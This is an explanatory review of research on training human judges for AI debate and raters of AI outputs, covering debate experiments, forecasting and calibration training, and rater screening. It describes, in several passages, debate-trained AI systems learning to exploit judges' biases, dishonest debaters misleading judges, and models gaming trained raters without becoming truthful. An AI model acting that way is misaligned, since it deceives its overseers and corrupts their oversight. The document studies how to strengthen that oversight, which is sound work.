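# Training people to judge AI debates and AI outputs

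## What did Irving and Askell ask, and what would count as an answer?

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Debate is related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards the outputs that human raters prefer. In both methods, the systems learn to produce whatever people judge to be better, but a debate judge also hears from an opponent that has an incentive to point out flaws.

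In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, asked whether people are good enough at judging debates and, if not, whether training could make them so. The AI systems of 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with people as both the debaters and the judge. This meant that a psychologist could run an experiment to study a question about machine learning.

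### The judge's part in a debate

Irving and Askell give the example of a personal assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. Red objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, and Bali wins. The judge only had to assess one small claim about passport processing, which a person can check, and didn't have to compare all the world's destinations or even think of the passport. The debate could have turned to many other issues (the heat, the jet lag, the cost), but if both debaters are skilled, the argument they had is evidence about the ones they didn't, because Red would have used a stronger objection to Bali if it had seen one.

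If the trip starts in ten days but the judge is reassured by the brisk reply and doesn't notice, Blue still wins and earns the same reward as for a sound argument. The debaters are rewarded only for winning, so a judge who reliably falls for brisk replies will, over many debates, train systems to specialise in them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that if features unrelated to correctness sway judges, training may reward models for exploiting those features.

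Occasional judging errors do much less harm than systematic ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer would have to make for the safety of a debate-trained system. They expect random judging errors to average out over training. Their concern is systematic error, such as a bias or an emotional reaction that a debater can trigger repeatedly. A training programme would therefore probably achieve more by removing one bias that all the judges share than by making each judge slightly less careless.

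### Amplification and the threshold

Irving and Askell hoped that the best strategy in the debate game would be to give true and useful answers. Whether it is depends on the judge. Some judges will drop a bias once a debater exposes it, so debate with them could end up unbiased. Others can check facts but don't know where to look, and an honest debater can show them. But if a judge enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed, debaters will keep confirming it, and a judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and then reject the argument that explains what is wrong with it. If so, debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses, and it should work only if the judge's ability is above some threshold.

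Majority voting has a similar threshold, which is simple to calculate. By Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention when they discuss teams of judges, a majority vote among independent judges is more accurate than a single judge if each is right more than 50% of the time, and less accurate if each is right less than 50% of the time. For example, if three judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, their majority is right about 35% of the time.

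Irving and Askell offer no such derivation for debate, and they call the threshold model "only intuition". The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold, since people can reason about almost anything but are also full of biases.

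How good a judge needs to be may also depend on the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tentatively suggests that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate, although its human judges, presumably the furthest from the debaters in ability, did benefit. If so, a judge who is good enough for one generation of AI systems might not be good enough for the next.

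### The fourth question

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* contains seven questions for experiment, and the fourth begins, "Can we train people to be better judges?" The candidate methods are peer review, practice, debiasing (teaching people to notice and correct typical errors of judgement), formal training such as argument mapping (drawing a case as a diagram of claims, with the reasons for and against each), expert panels and tournaments. Irving and Askell ask which of these work best, but they don't rank them or give any data.

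Not every method on the list works by training the judge. Practice, debiasing and argument mapping change how a person judges. An expert panel replaces one judge with several, and peer review adds a second reader, so either could produce better verdicts without anyone learning anything. A tournament may teach its entrants, or it may only show who was already good.

Irving and Askell took forecasting as their model. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a large study of people predicting world events, identified amateurs who outperformed their peers and many professionals for years. These "superforecasters" succeeded partly by using methods that other people could practise, and brief training helped ordinary forecasters too. Irving and Askell thought that, in the best case, researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" and then be confident that optimal debate in front of them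 would produce aligned behaviour.

The analogy between forecasting and judging debates is weaker than it sounds. Forecasters eventually find out whether most of their forecasts were right, but debate is for questions with no other source of truth. Irving and Askell point out that if there were one, developers could train on it directly. A well-trained debater on the wrong side will also look for an argument that fools the judge, whereas nobody arranges world events to fool forecasters.

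The difference between engineering and science gave Irving and Askell a better reason for optimism. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in everyday life, so coaching the subjects first would spoil the result. An engineer who needs reliable verdicts can train judges if necessary and remove people who still give poor data, as long as the filter does not introduce too much bias. But Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people for tens of millions of short interactions, and a method that takes months of private tuition per judge would be of little use at that scale.

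### Selection, training and rules

A team that wants more accurate verdicts can select better judges, train the judges it has, or change the rules of the debate. A rise in average accuracy isn't enough to tell which of these caused it. For example, if half the judges in a group are right 60% of the time and half are right 80% of the time, and the weaker half leaves, the group's accuracy rises from 70% to 80% even though no judge has improved.

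Changes to the rules can mislead in the same way. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which even the layperson present picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know to correct the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different question, the organisers let a judge interrupt with questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but the result changed without anyone training the judges.

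Some judging errors can be fixed either by training judges or by changing the rules of the debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, noticed that judges sometimes erred by ending a debate before the debaters could answer the judge's latest line of thought. One could teach judges to wait, or, as the paper suggests, require an extra round whenever a judge has just changed sides, which would work even with untrained judges. Training is worthwhile where no simple rule will do, or where the skill carries over to debates under different rules.

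### What a test of training needs

Experimenters need questions with known answers, or they cannot score anyone. The judge must not know the answer, and the wrong answer must be plausible. Otherwise, the honest side wins even with a poor judge.

They also need to assign people to training at random. Volunteers for a course in argument mapping probably reason better than those who decline it, so comparing the two groups would make the course look more effective than it is. Afterwards both groups should judge new questions, preferably on new subjects. The third question on the 2019 list is whether judging ability carries over between domains, and Irving and Askell say that if it doesn't, they would have little confidence in judges who face new arguments from highly capable AI.

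Debaters who argue well for the wrong side are the hardest thing to supply. The experiment needs to show whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and it can't do that with mediocre liars. Experts in a subject may have no practice at building a coherent false story. Human liars also reveal themselves by their tone of voice or the extra time they need to invent things. Irving and Askell tried a game in which two debaters describe a hidden picture of a cat or a dog. They realised that a judge could ruin it by asking each player for as many details as possible in 15 seconds, since lying quickly is hard. A judge who practised on such a game, and was told after each verdict whether it was right, might learn that trick and score better without becoming any readier for an AI system that lies fluently. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of these tells, though not all.

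Debaters adapt to the judge, so training the judge changes which arguments win. A strict test would train the judges, let the debaters practise against them, and then measure the benefit. That is slow and expensive, but a test that skips the debaters' practice may overstate the benefit.

### Accuracy, calibration and the logarithmic score

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that are right. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Michael and colleagues define a perfectly calibrated judge as one who is correct X% of the time when reporting X% confidence. A judge can do well on accuracy and badly on calibration, or the reverse.

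The logarithmic score combines them. The judge divides 100% between the two answers, and the score is log2(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer. Full confidence in the right answer scores 0, an even split scores −1, and full confidence in the wrong answer scores minus infinity. Michael and colleagues scored real debate judges this way and subtracted 0.05 for every extra round the judge asked for. The rule is strictly proper, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score only by reporting their true confidence. If a judge is right with probability a and states confidence q, the expected score is a·log2(q) + (1 − a)·log2(1 − q), which is highest when q equals a.

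Take an invented judge who is right 80% of the time but always says 95%. Four times in five the score is log2(0.95), about −0.07, and one time in five it is log2(0.05), about −4.32, for an average of −0.92. Some variations:

| Right | Says | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | −0.92 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.72 |
| 80% | 97% | −1.05 |
| 85% | 95% | −0.71 |
| any | 50% | −1.00 |

Someone can answer 50% every time without reading the debate. The overconfident judge scores only 0.08 higher than that person. With the same verdicts and honestly reported confidence, the judge would have scored 0.28 higher. At 97% confidence, the judge would score lower than someone who always answers 50%.

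The table also shows that two courses can earn nearly the same score while improving different things. One course might raise a judge's accuracy from 80% to 85% but leave their stated confidence at 95%, for a score of −0.71. Another might change no verdicts but lower the judge's stated confidence to 80%, for a score of −0.72. If the AI systems' reward depends only on which side wins, the second course doesn't change their rewards. Experimenters therefore need to report accuracy and calibration separately as well as the combined score.

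### The question on today's agendas

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where Irving now works, has taken up much of the 2019 programme. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists eight subproblems on systematic human error and credits Irving and Askell as the inspiration for them. The subproblems concern weighting ratings by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting raters discuss a case first, giving them more time, finding surface signs that an AI's answer is trustworthy, letting raters question the model, giving them AI assistants, and having one copy of a model criticise another. None is about training raters, and the closest the agenda comes is a passing question about whether people can learn how much time a judgement deserves.

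AISI may leave out training because it frames the task as mechanism design, the study of rules that get good results from people as they are. Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving and all hold posts at AISI, have a similar list. They expect good human input to be among the most challenging parts of their safety argument, and they hope to get it through better tools, the right number and type of judges, and protocols that let debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge. These measures select judges, support them or set rules for the debate, but don't train them. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social properties of human judgements "strikingly under-examined", even though alignment training relies on those judgements at every stage. AISI gives no reason for leaving out training, and its agenda contains no evidence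 that training fails.

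## Do people judge debates better after practice and feedback?

Debate helped human judges in four experiments, but none of the research teams randomly assigned judges to training or no training, so the results don't answer this question. Two of the teams recorded why judges went wrong, which gives a rough upper limit on how much training could help.

### Feedback after every debate

Michael and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what Irving and Askell had in mind, at New York University between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

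Each question was about a science fiction story that only the debaters could read. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, asked questions, and chose whether to continue the debate.

After the judge ended the session, everyone learned the right answer and filled in a form, on which the judge explained what had gone right or wrong. A leaderboard ranked the judges by average score. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback to get the best judging they could, and did not set out to measure its effect.

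The judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. Their accuracy was 74% in 96 consultancies, where a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Some of the questions were faulty, so Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

Michael and colleagues don't report how accuracy changed as judges completed more debates, so it's unclear how much of the 84% accuracy came from practice and feedback. Even with that data, the effect would be hard to isolate, because the judges and debaters were the same people and got the same feedback. If the dishonest debaters improved as fast as the judges, accuracy would stay flat even though everyone was learning.

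Practice probably doesn't explain the gap between debate and consultancy either. The consultancies began only in June, when many of the judges already had months of experience with debates, so practice should have favoured consultancy, if anything. However, the group's membership changed over the summer.

The team also held regular meetings to review incorrect verdicts. Participants had plenty of experience with human debates by the time these began, so they mostly discussed consultancy and sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, argued. Some of the resulting advice is general, such as pressing the lone adviser in a consultancy for evidence against the other answer. Other tips only work on a particular opponent, such as asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story, because a model arguing for the wrong answer might give away the right one.

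GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Tricks for spotting when GPT-4 is misleading might not work on a model that is better at it.

### Training, then a test without feedback

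*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories and questions, but the debaters were large language models (LLMs). In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the most persuasive one.

They recruited 30 judges through an annotation platform, trained them, and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They didn't select for accuracy because a developer would have no answer key for the questions that matter, but judges chosen for agreement could also share the same mistakes.

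The 21 judges then worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks while the researchers adjusted the experiment. The main test followed, with 47 new questions and 953 judgments. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, to limit learning effects. This design is closer than the New York experiment to how developers would have to use trained judges, who would learn on questions with known answers and then judge questions whose answers aren't known.

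In the main test, judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. But Khan and colleagues had no untrained group judging the same debates, so the 88% could be due to the training, the selection, the quality of the debaters or the ease of the questions.

The weekly batches don't show whether judges improve with practice and feedback. When judges read finished transcripts, their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments. The researchers changed the debating models, prompts, word limits and questions as they went, so these differences can't be read as a learning curve. Even the lowest accuracy was high, which left little room for improvement.

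### Which errors could training remove?

Both teams read through the wrong verdicts and labelled the causes, often more than one per verdict. These are the shares of wrong debate verdicts with each label:

| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | impossible |
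| Honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |

The first column covers very few debates. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so the 38% represents nine debates and the 25% represents six. In another two, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately.

If training in careful reading had corrected the judgment in all nine debates where the judge missed an argument, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. That estimate is generous, because some of the nine had other problems too. In the later experiment, judges were wrong in 12% of debates and missed something in a quarter of those, so missing nothing would have raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

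Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds, partly to prevent early stopping, a failure they already knew about. Teaching judges to ask better questions may not help much in debates, because judges who could question the AI debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. Questioning may matter more in consultancy, where judges in both experiments most often failed because they couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

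The largest gain came from adding judges. When Khan and colleagues pooled several verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to the more confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They don't know whether pooling made up for the judges' lapses or for weak performances by the honest debaters. Either way, any gain from a training course would need to be compared with the gain from simply asking more people.

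Differences between judges are another reason to hope that judging is a skill. In New York, the top two judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, and the top half were all at least 90% accurate. Some of this is luck, though. A judge with an 84% chance of being right each time would get 18 debates in a row right about 4% of the time, and the top two are the best of up to 19 people. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for chance, and its estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 79% of the time and a judge one standard deviation above average about 90%. That is a real difference, but it could come from talent or prior debating experience as easily as from anything a course could teach.

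### Confidence near certainty

The New York judges had unusually good conditions for learning how confident to be. An on-screen graph showed the score they would get if either answer proved right, and they learned the correct answer after every verdict. Yet when they reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be too cautious. The overconfidence at the top of the scale persisted despite the feedback, and one can't tell whether feedback had reduced it without comparing early and late debates. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for future judges, but they haven't tested the combination.

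In debates with AI systems, Khan and colleagues found the opposite problem: judges were underconfident. Judges could report at most 95% confidence, so they couldn't claim to be nearly certain. A cap like this takes no time to teach, unlike a calibration course.

### Judges with little or no practice

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online for five experiments, and each person judged only once. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

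Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. With consultancy it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance. So people can benefit from a debate without practice at judging one, but the 16-point rise is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started well below 50%, and people who are guessing tend to score closer to 50% when they guess again.

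In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked judges to rate claims about COVID-19 as true or false. They recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views, and GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Calibration changed more. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. After debate, judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231, going from worse than always answering 50% to slightly better. In consultancy, a single adviser made judges more confident without making them more accurate, and their score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335.

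All 68 judges had some practice before the debates, having first done about seven consultancies each on average. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore combines the effects of debate, practice and selection. The rise within the debate sessions is more reliable evidence for debate, since it compares the same people before and after. It doesn't show whether practice helps, because Rahman and colleagues don't report whether judges did better in their later sessions than in their first.

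### Why the percentages can't be compared

Set side by side, the four experiments seem to favour training:

| Experiment | Practice and feedback | Before or without debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Right answer after every debate | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Training, then no feedback | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | About seven consultancies first | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
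| Carro and colleagues | None | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.75% |

The two groups with the most preparation scored highest, but their task was also the easiest in one important respect. Their debaters could quote from a story, the software confirmed that the quotations were real, and the judges had no prior opinion about the story. An honest debater could often settle the matter by finding the right passage. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text to quote from, and many of their judges started out believing something false. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters both factual and misinformation sources to cite, and their judges had lived through the pandemic and had views on it.

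The debaters also affect accuracy, even when the judges stay the same. In New York, accuracy was 84% with human debaters and 78% with GPT-4. In January 2024, after the main test had begun, Khan and colleagues ran a further experiment with weaker AI debaters. Judges were less accurate than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, although they had more practice by then than ever. Without accounting for the change in debaters, that drop would suggest that practice makes judges worse.

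Comparing gains instead of final scores doesn't solve the problem, because a judge who starts at 41% due to a false belief has a different kind of mistake to correct than one who starts at 50% because they haven't read the story. The useful comparison is between trained and untrained judges who read the same debates.

### How large would an experiment have to be?

Suppose untrained judges are right 76% of the time and a course would raise this to 84%. The course would then remove a third of their errors, which is a good result for any training. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is

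n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.76 × 0.24 + 0.84 × 0.16] / (0.84 − 0.76)² ≈ 390.

Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates. If they had trained half of their judges and split the debates evenly between trained and untrained judges, they could have reliably detected only an increase in accuracy from 76% to about 92%, roughly the highest accuracy they thought possible on their questions.

The figure of 390 judgments per group also holds only if every judgment comes from a different person. Several verdicts from one judge carry less information than the same number from different judges, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's verdicts. With ten judgments each and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so each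 group needs about 570 judgments, or 57 judges. Khan and colleagues collected plenty of judgments, but their 21 judges would have been too few to test training. With only ten or eleven judges per group, the effect of a couple of gifted people in one group could be mistaken for the effect of a course.

Separating the effect of feedback from that of practice would require a third group of the same size that practises without learning the answers, bringing the total to about 1,700 judgments. At the 11 minutes per session that Rahman and colleagues report, the judging would take a little over 300 hours, plus training time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, so an ordinary research team could run an experiment of this size now that AI systems can supply the debates.

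## Does training help forecasters and raters of AI outputs?

None of the debate teams compared trained judges with untrained ones, but other researchers have made that comparison on similar tasks. Training usually helped modestly. People learned to forecast better in under an hour, and to recognise AI-written text after seeing the right answers to a few examples. Their skills carried over to new tasks much less reliably.

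### An hour of training for forecasters

Irving and Askell cite the Good Judgment Project as an example of trainable judgement. The project competed in four yearly forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could revise their estimates until each question closed.

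*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to probability training, scenario training (imagining several ways events could unfold) or no training. They also randomly assigned each person to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in a team.

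The probability module took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events (the reference class) have happened before, and to average the estimates of polls, models and expert panels. It also warned them about overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates, and included questions along the way to check their understanding.

The project measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50, double the figure on the scale Rahman and colleagues used. These are the average scores for forecasts from the middle two weeks of a question's life:

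| | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, probability training | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training improved the score by 0.03 or 0.04, and teamwork by 0.06 to 0.08. For scale, someone who always gave the true outcome a 55% chance would score about 0.40, and someone who always gave it 58% about 0.36. That gain is small for one forecast but easy to repeat over thousands.

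Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) followed the training through all four years in *Developing expert political judgment* and found that it improved scores by 6 to 11%. Trained forecasters were ahead at the start of each season and still ahead at the end, eight to ten months later. The project revised the module every year and let people reread it, so these results don't show that the benefit of a single hour of training lasts four years.

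Training significantly improved accuracy every year, but forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who revised their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, but they chose to revise more, so they may have been keener or better forecasters anyway.

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters which lessons they had used in each explanation. Forecasts that relied on reference classes were more accurate, while those that used the lessons on politics were not. This is only a correlation, but it weakens the analogy with debate, because a judge usually has no reference class for whether a particular claim about a story is true. A judge could perhaps use a substitute, such as how often unanswered objections turn out to be sound, but someone would first have to collect that data.

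### Selection, teamwork and a dispute over the data

Superforecasters did far better than anyone else. Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best performers of the first year, about the top 2%, in five elite teams, which scored 0.19 on the measure in the table, compared with 0.28 for ordinary trained teams. The superforecasters didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, so their first-year results can't have been mostly luck.

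A 45-minute course doesn't turn an average forecaster into a superforecaster, but it's harder to say what made superforecasters so good. The project did not keep a random half of its top performers in their original conditions, so nobody can separate their talent from the benefit of working together. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

Even the modest effect of training is disputed. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, and someone who picks easy questions or waits until the outcome is nearly clear will look more skilled than they are. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first two years of data with a statistical model that separates ability from these choices. In the best-fitting models, the effects of training and teamwork on ability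 shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed.

The original analysis had partly dealt with this problem. It compared scores within each question, which removes the advantage of picking easy questions, and the effect of training remained after adjusting for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. In her reply, *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers argues that choosing questions and timing well is part of being a good forecaster. She proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

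Hauenstein and colleagues ask the more useful question for debate. A judge is given a question and has to answer it from the evidence in the debate, so learning to pick questions or wait for news would not help. From the third year, the project's training included advice on choosing which questions to answer.

### Learning how confident to be

Calibration is easier to teach than accuracy. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, every participant saw a graph of their stated confidence against their accuracy and discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

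The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why.

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) retested 15 of the trained people between three months and a year later, and compared them with 12 untrained people on 500 questions. The untrained group said they were certain of 22% of their answers and got 85% of those right. The trained group said they were certain of only 10% and got 96% of those right. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 67% for the trained group and 68% for the untrained group.

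This apparently lasting success may only mean that the trained group learned to be less confident in general. When questions get easier, a well-calibrated person's confidence should rise as much as their accuracy. The trained group's confidence rose only 30% as much as their accuracy, and the untrained group's rose 37% as much. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff admit that the trained group might have been lucky to get a test about as hard as their practice questions.

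*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) found the same weakness in a commercial course. The study tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after three to four hours of online training. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Before the course, their ranges were too narrow, a sign of overconfidence, but they were underconfident on the true-or-false questions.

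After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better, but their true-or-false judgements were even more underconfident. Their average bias across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1, but only because the remaining overconfidence in the ranges offset the underconfidence in the true-or-false judgements. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't improve more on the other. The study had no untrained group, so taking the test twice could explain some of the change, but Kelly and Mandel's explanation that the course mostly taught people to be less sure is plausible.

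A course like this might have helped the New York debate judges, who were overconfident near certainty, but it would probably have made the underconfident judges in Khan and colleagues' study worse. Anyone planning to train judges should first measure whether the judges are overconfident or underconfident.

### Confidence and knowledge need different lessons

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether better calibration also makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. They then randomly assigned the students to personal feedback on their calibration, a half-hour lecture on art history, or an unrelated task, and tested them again with new slides. On the harder slides, the results were:

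| Training | Correct before | Correct after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 58% | 60% | 19 points | 17 points |
| Calibration feedback | 56% | 58% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Art history lecture | 57% | 71% | 18 points | 18 points |

Feedback made the students less overconfident but hardly more accurate. The lecture made them much more accurate but didn't reduce their overconfidence, which rose from 4 points to 11 on the easier slides. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had already found that feedback on calibration improved football forecasters' calibration. Feedback on how well they told likely winners from likely losers didn't improve any aspect of their forecasts.

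A developer who wants to change which debaters win needs something like the art history lecture. Such a lecture requires a teacher who knows the subject, so it helps a judge who lacks some background knowledge, but helps much less when no expert understands the topic being debated. The Good Judgment Project's module improved both calibration and discrimination, perhaps because it taught people where to look for evidence as well as how confident to be.

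### Learning to spot AI text

Researchers have also trained people on AI outputs directly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both texts in a pair continued the same source, so they had similar topics and styles. Participants said which text was easier to read and which one they thought a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

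The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to learn the right answer after each pair. The others saw only their overall result at the end. Neither group got advice about what to look for. Over 17 scored pairs, the feedback group was right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%) and the other group 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%). The feedback group's odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group didn't improve.

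Participants tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, and much of what they learned was to drop this false belief. They found the AI text easier to read about 70% of the time. They also expected AI to write in a stiff, formal style. Without feedback, some people kept using a bad rule and were repeatedly wrong. Using AI often in daily life made no measurable difference, which suggests that exposure without correction doesn't teach much.

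People were about equally confident on average with and without feedback, but feedback changed how their confidence related to their accuracy. Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they were, and their most confident answers were right less than half the time. With feedback, this pattern disappeared, and the most confident answers were usually right. But after the researchers accounted for readability and other factors, the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not statistically significant.

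This is the cleanest evidence here that simple feedback can improve judgements of AI outputs. Both groups judged the same number of pairs, so practice can't explain the difference. Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues (2021), which compared three kinds of brief instruction in the same skill. All three raised scores, but only training with examples had a significant effect.

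Still, recognising a style is a different task from judging whether a claim is true. All the AI texts came from one version of GPT-4o on fixed settings, so participants may have learned that model's habits in Czech. The experiment had no final round that used another model or withheld feedback. False arguments needn't differ in style from true ones, since the same model can write both sides of a debate. If a developer rewarded models for text preferred by raters trained this way, the models could learn to drop those habits without becoming more truthful.

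### How developers prepare raters

Developers already train the people who rate AI outputs, but mostly to apply a set of instructions consistently. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a team of about 40 contractors.

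Candidates first took a screening test. They flagged sensitive content and ranked a model's answers, and the researchers checked how often these labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The researchers used soft cutoffs of roughly 75% agreement and a grade of 6.

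The successful candidates then went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions for each task, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Their main task was to rank several answers to the same prompt. They were told to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so a rater who followed the instructions perfectly could rank the same two answers differently in each phase.

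Screened raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% in a separate group who had not taken the screening test. This gives no sign that screening made raters more consistent, but it doesn't show that screening is useless, because raters were not assigned to the groups at random.

Agreement between raters is a poor measure of their accuracy. Suppose two raters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 73% of the time, each is right either about 84% of the time or only about 16% of the time.

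The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If every rater prefers the more confident answer, they will almost always agree, even if that answer is often wrong. Training raters on the same guidelines can increase agreement in this way. Comparing their answers with the researchers' labels helps only where those labels are correct.

Even with written guidelines, raters have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and different raters use that discretion differently, according to evidence cited in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites experiments in which people overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train an AI system.

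### Teaching raters a standard

Workplace psychologists have long used similar training to teach managers to rate job performance. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains what each part of the rating scale means and gives examples of good, average and poor work. Trainees then rate recorded examples and learn how far their ratings are from those of experts.

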